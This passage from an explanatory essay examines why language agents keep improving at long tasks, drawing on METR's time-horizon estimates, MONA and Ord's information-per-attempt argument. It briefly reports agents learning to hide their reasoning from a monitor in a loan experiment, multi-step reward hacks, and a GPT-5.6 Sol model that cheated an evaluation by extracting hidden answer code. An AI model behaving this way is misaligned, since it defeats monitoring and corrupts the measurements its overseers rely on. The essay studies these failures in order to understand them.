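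Another objection is that MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks but doesn't prevent a model from pursuing them for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo that a model trained on immediate rewards might still learn to plan ahead. This matters more for pretrained models, which may already have learned to make such plans, than for robots that start from random movements.

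The evidence also comes from very short tasks. Both experiments with language models had two steps. The longer experiment was a toy game in which the researchers could compute ideal approval and then add errors to it. When the errors were large, agents had to optimise over more steps to perform well, but at some number of steps they still performed well without the hack. None of these experiments required a judge to approve each of 64 turns in a software repair, where the judge would have the same difficulty foreseeing consequences that led Lang and colleagues to compare whole conversations.

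Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and fix. But they warn that if a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, training over the whole trajectory can teach even ordinary agents to hide their reasoning from the monitor, as happened in the loan experiment.

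## If the problems have returned, why do agents keep improving?

The calculations so far suggest that learning from a single verdict gets much harder as tasks get longer, but language agents have rapidly improved at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) puts the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours, an increase of at least four doublings in little more than a year.

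This progress is the strongest evidence against the claim that the two problems have returned. If these problems prevented agents from learning long tasks, progress should have stalled at tasks somewhere between one and 16 hours long.

### How far to trust the horizons

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. The table gives METR's estimates from January 2026.

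| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. When it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. It regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026.

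Cheating adds more uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above the 30-minute mark. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.5 is well above the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the improvement is very unlikely to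 be noise.

The improvement may not extend to every kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade, so they resemble the tasks for which verifiable rewards work best. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next set of evaluations, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring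 philosophical arguments.

An agent's trajectories also need not lengthen in proportion to its horizon. METR notes that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. If a better model can write a program in one turn that used to take 20 turns of debugging, the credit is divided among fewer turns. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore come from models completing long tasks in fewer turns.

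Still, agents seem to have become better at long sequences. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had mostly taught their small agent to recover from mistakes, so training plausibly explains at least part of this improvement.

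### What the 80% horizon adds

An agent could reach a long 50% horizon and still be too unreliable to use. If it fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon. This chance is 80% when $t = 0.32h$, so its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

The real gap is often wider. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

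If small errors building up over long sequences were the only cause of this gap, the ratio would be about 3. The actual ratio is larger, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all succeed only 1.6% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on the task and not on bad luck.

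With GRPO, an agent like this would learn nothing from the outcome rewards on two thirds of those tasks. It would need better exploration to solve the ones it always fails.

The 80% horizon has also grown quickly. METR says the 80% and 50% horizons have very similar trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Agents have therefore become more reliable, and they can also sometimes solve longer tasks.

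Naam doubts that this carries over to real work. From data that Google and OpenAI published in 2026, he estimates that their internal agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He says that METR's results, extrapolated to newer models, overestimate the real horizons by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI.

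Compared with the four hours for Mythos Preview, the gap is about 27-fold for Google and 15-fold for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR estimates task lengths by timing people who are new to a task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap, and real research also includes work that no program can grade.

Agents are improving on longer tasks even in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, so there is no sign that progress stops as tasks get longer. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training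 runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. A result that is either pass or fail, with a probability $p$ of passing, provides on average

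$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.23 bits at a success rate of 3.8% and to 0.08 bits at 99%. Making a nearly reliable agent more reliable is therefore expensive too, because most attempts succeed and reveal little.

In pretraining, by contrast, a model can learn from every token of text. Ord estimates that it learns at most 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits per token for most of training. He notes that METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including everything it read, and guesses that roughly a million of them were output. If training attempts are that long, an agent learns less than one bit per million tokens it generates, about a millionth of what it could learn from the same computation in pretraining.

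Longer tasks make this worse if each turn can ruin the attempt, because the outcome can become more predictable and its information is spread over more turns. With a 95% chance of success per turn, a 16-turn attempt provides 0.99 bits, or 0.062 bits per turn. A 64-turn attempt provides 0.23 bits, or 0.0036 per turn, which is 17 times less per turn for a task four times as long. Preferences are even less efficient, because each comparison requires two attempts.

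Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may not reach them in either kind of training. A bit about whether the agent succeeded may also be much more useful than a bit about the wording of a random web comment. Scores for partial success could provide more than one bit, although he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

Another objection is that a pretrained agent may not need much information. Finding one good approach among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits. Finding a response that the starting model gives once in a million samples takes about 20 bits, while finding one with a probability of $10^{-94}$, as in the earlier random-token example, would take about 312. Pretraining has already supplied most of the information, and reinforcement learning has to supply the rest. But an algorithm that gives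 every turn equal credit may waste much of the information it receives.

Ord asks how his argument fits with the success of reinforcement learning. His best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills well but produces less general ability than pretraining did. The weak results on METR's open-ended tasks are consistent with this, although they could also reflect the difficulty of judging such work.

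### Three explanations

Stronger starting models could have postponed the problems. If failures occur at a constant rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 1.15% chance of failing per minute of human work, compared with 0.07% for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. Starting with fewer failures makes both problems easier. Hou and colleagues' two models fit this explanation, since the newer one solved nearly five times as many software tasks before they trained it.

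However, Ord argued in October 2025 that developers had made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. They may have found better data or methods, but METR measures the horizons of finished models, so its results don't show how much each stage of training contributed. The developer of a newer starting model may also have already trained it with reinforcement learning.

Another possibility is that developers simply paid for inefficient learning. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to human time, a pass-or-fail result on a 16-hour task costs 16 times as much as one on a one-hour task. Developers could afford that if they had spent very little on reinforcement learning before. Ord says in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this happened. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a finished model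 use 100 times as much computation on each answer. He expects such increases in training to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Ord's estimate comes from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, so it may not apply to other methods or to later models.

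*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives some support to the idea that learning is inefficient. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Developers did use much more of it, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. However, METR measured horizons above eight hours only months later, in 2026.

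Evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and attributed most of it to help from AI. But these findings concern only the acceleration. Compute could still have produced much of the underlying progress, and AI help could have improved any part of development. Naam also cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

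The remaining explanation is that developers already use finer feedback. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that when final results are uninformative, researchers commonly create signals for individual steps. The survey doesn't show whether companies do this in their best models. Golubev and colleagues' software agent made large gains on tasks lasting dozens of turns without finer credit assignment, but they may not extend to 16-hour tasks.

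Some of the growth may have required no learning. Chen and colleagues point out that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, stores its notes and handles errors. METR uses several harnesses and chooses among them based on the model.

Better starting models and more compute together seem enough to explain the public evidence. More compute allows more attempts, and a stronger model gets more information from each one. Finer feedback may also have contributed, but no public evidence shows that the longest horizons depend on it.

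### How to tell them apart

A developer could test the explanations by starting several training runs from the same model, with the same harness and total compute. Some runs would give every turn equal credit for the final outcome, and others would add credit for individual turns. The tasks would need to range from about ten turns to several hundred and be known to be solvable. If finer feedback explains how agents handle long tasks, its advantage should grow with task length and persist when all runs train for longer. If equal credit eventually catches up, the extra compute it needed would directly measure its inefficiency.

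Repeating the runs with an older and a newer starting model would show how much the starting model matters. Measuring both models' horizons before reinforcement learning would also help, although a pretrained model needs a suitable harness for a fair test. If better starting models explain most of the progress, most of the difference in horizon should exist before reinforcement learning. The researchers should also report 80% horizons and count the tasks on which every attempt fails, because the average can improve while training makes no progress on some tasks.

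The companies with the longest-horizon agents are best placed to run these experiments, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.
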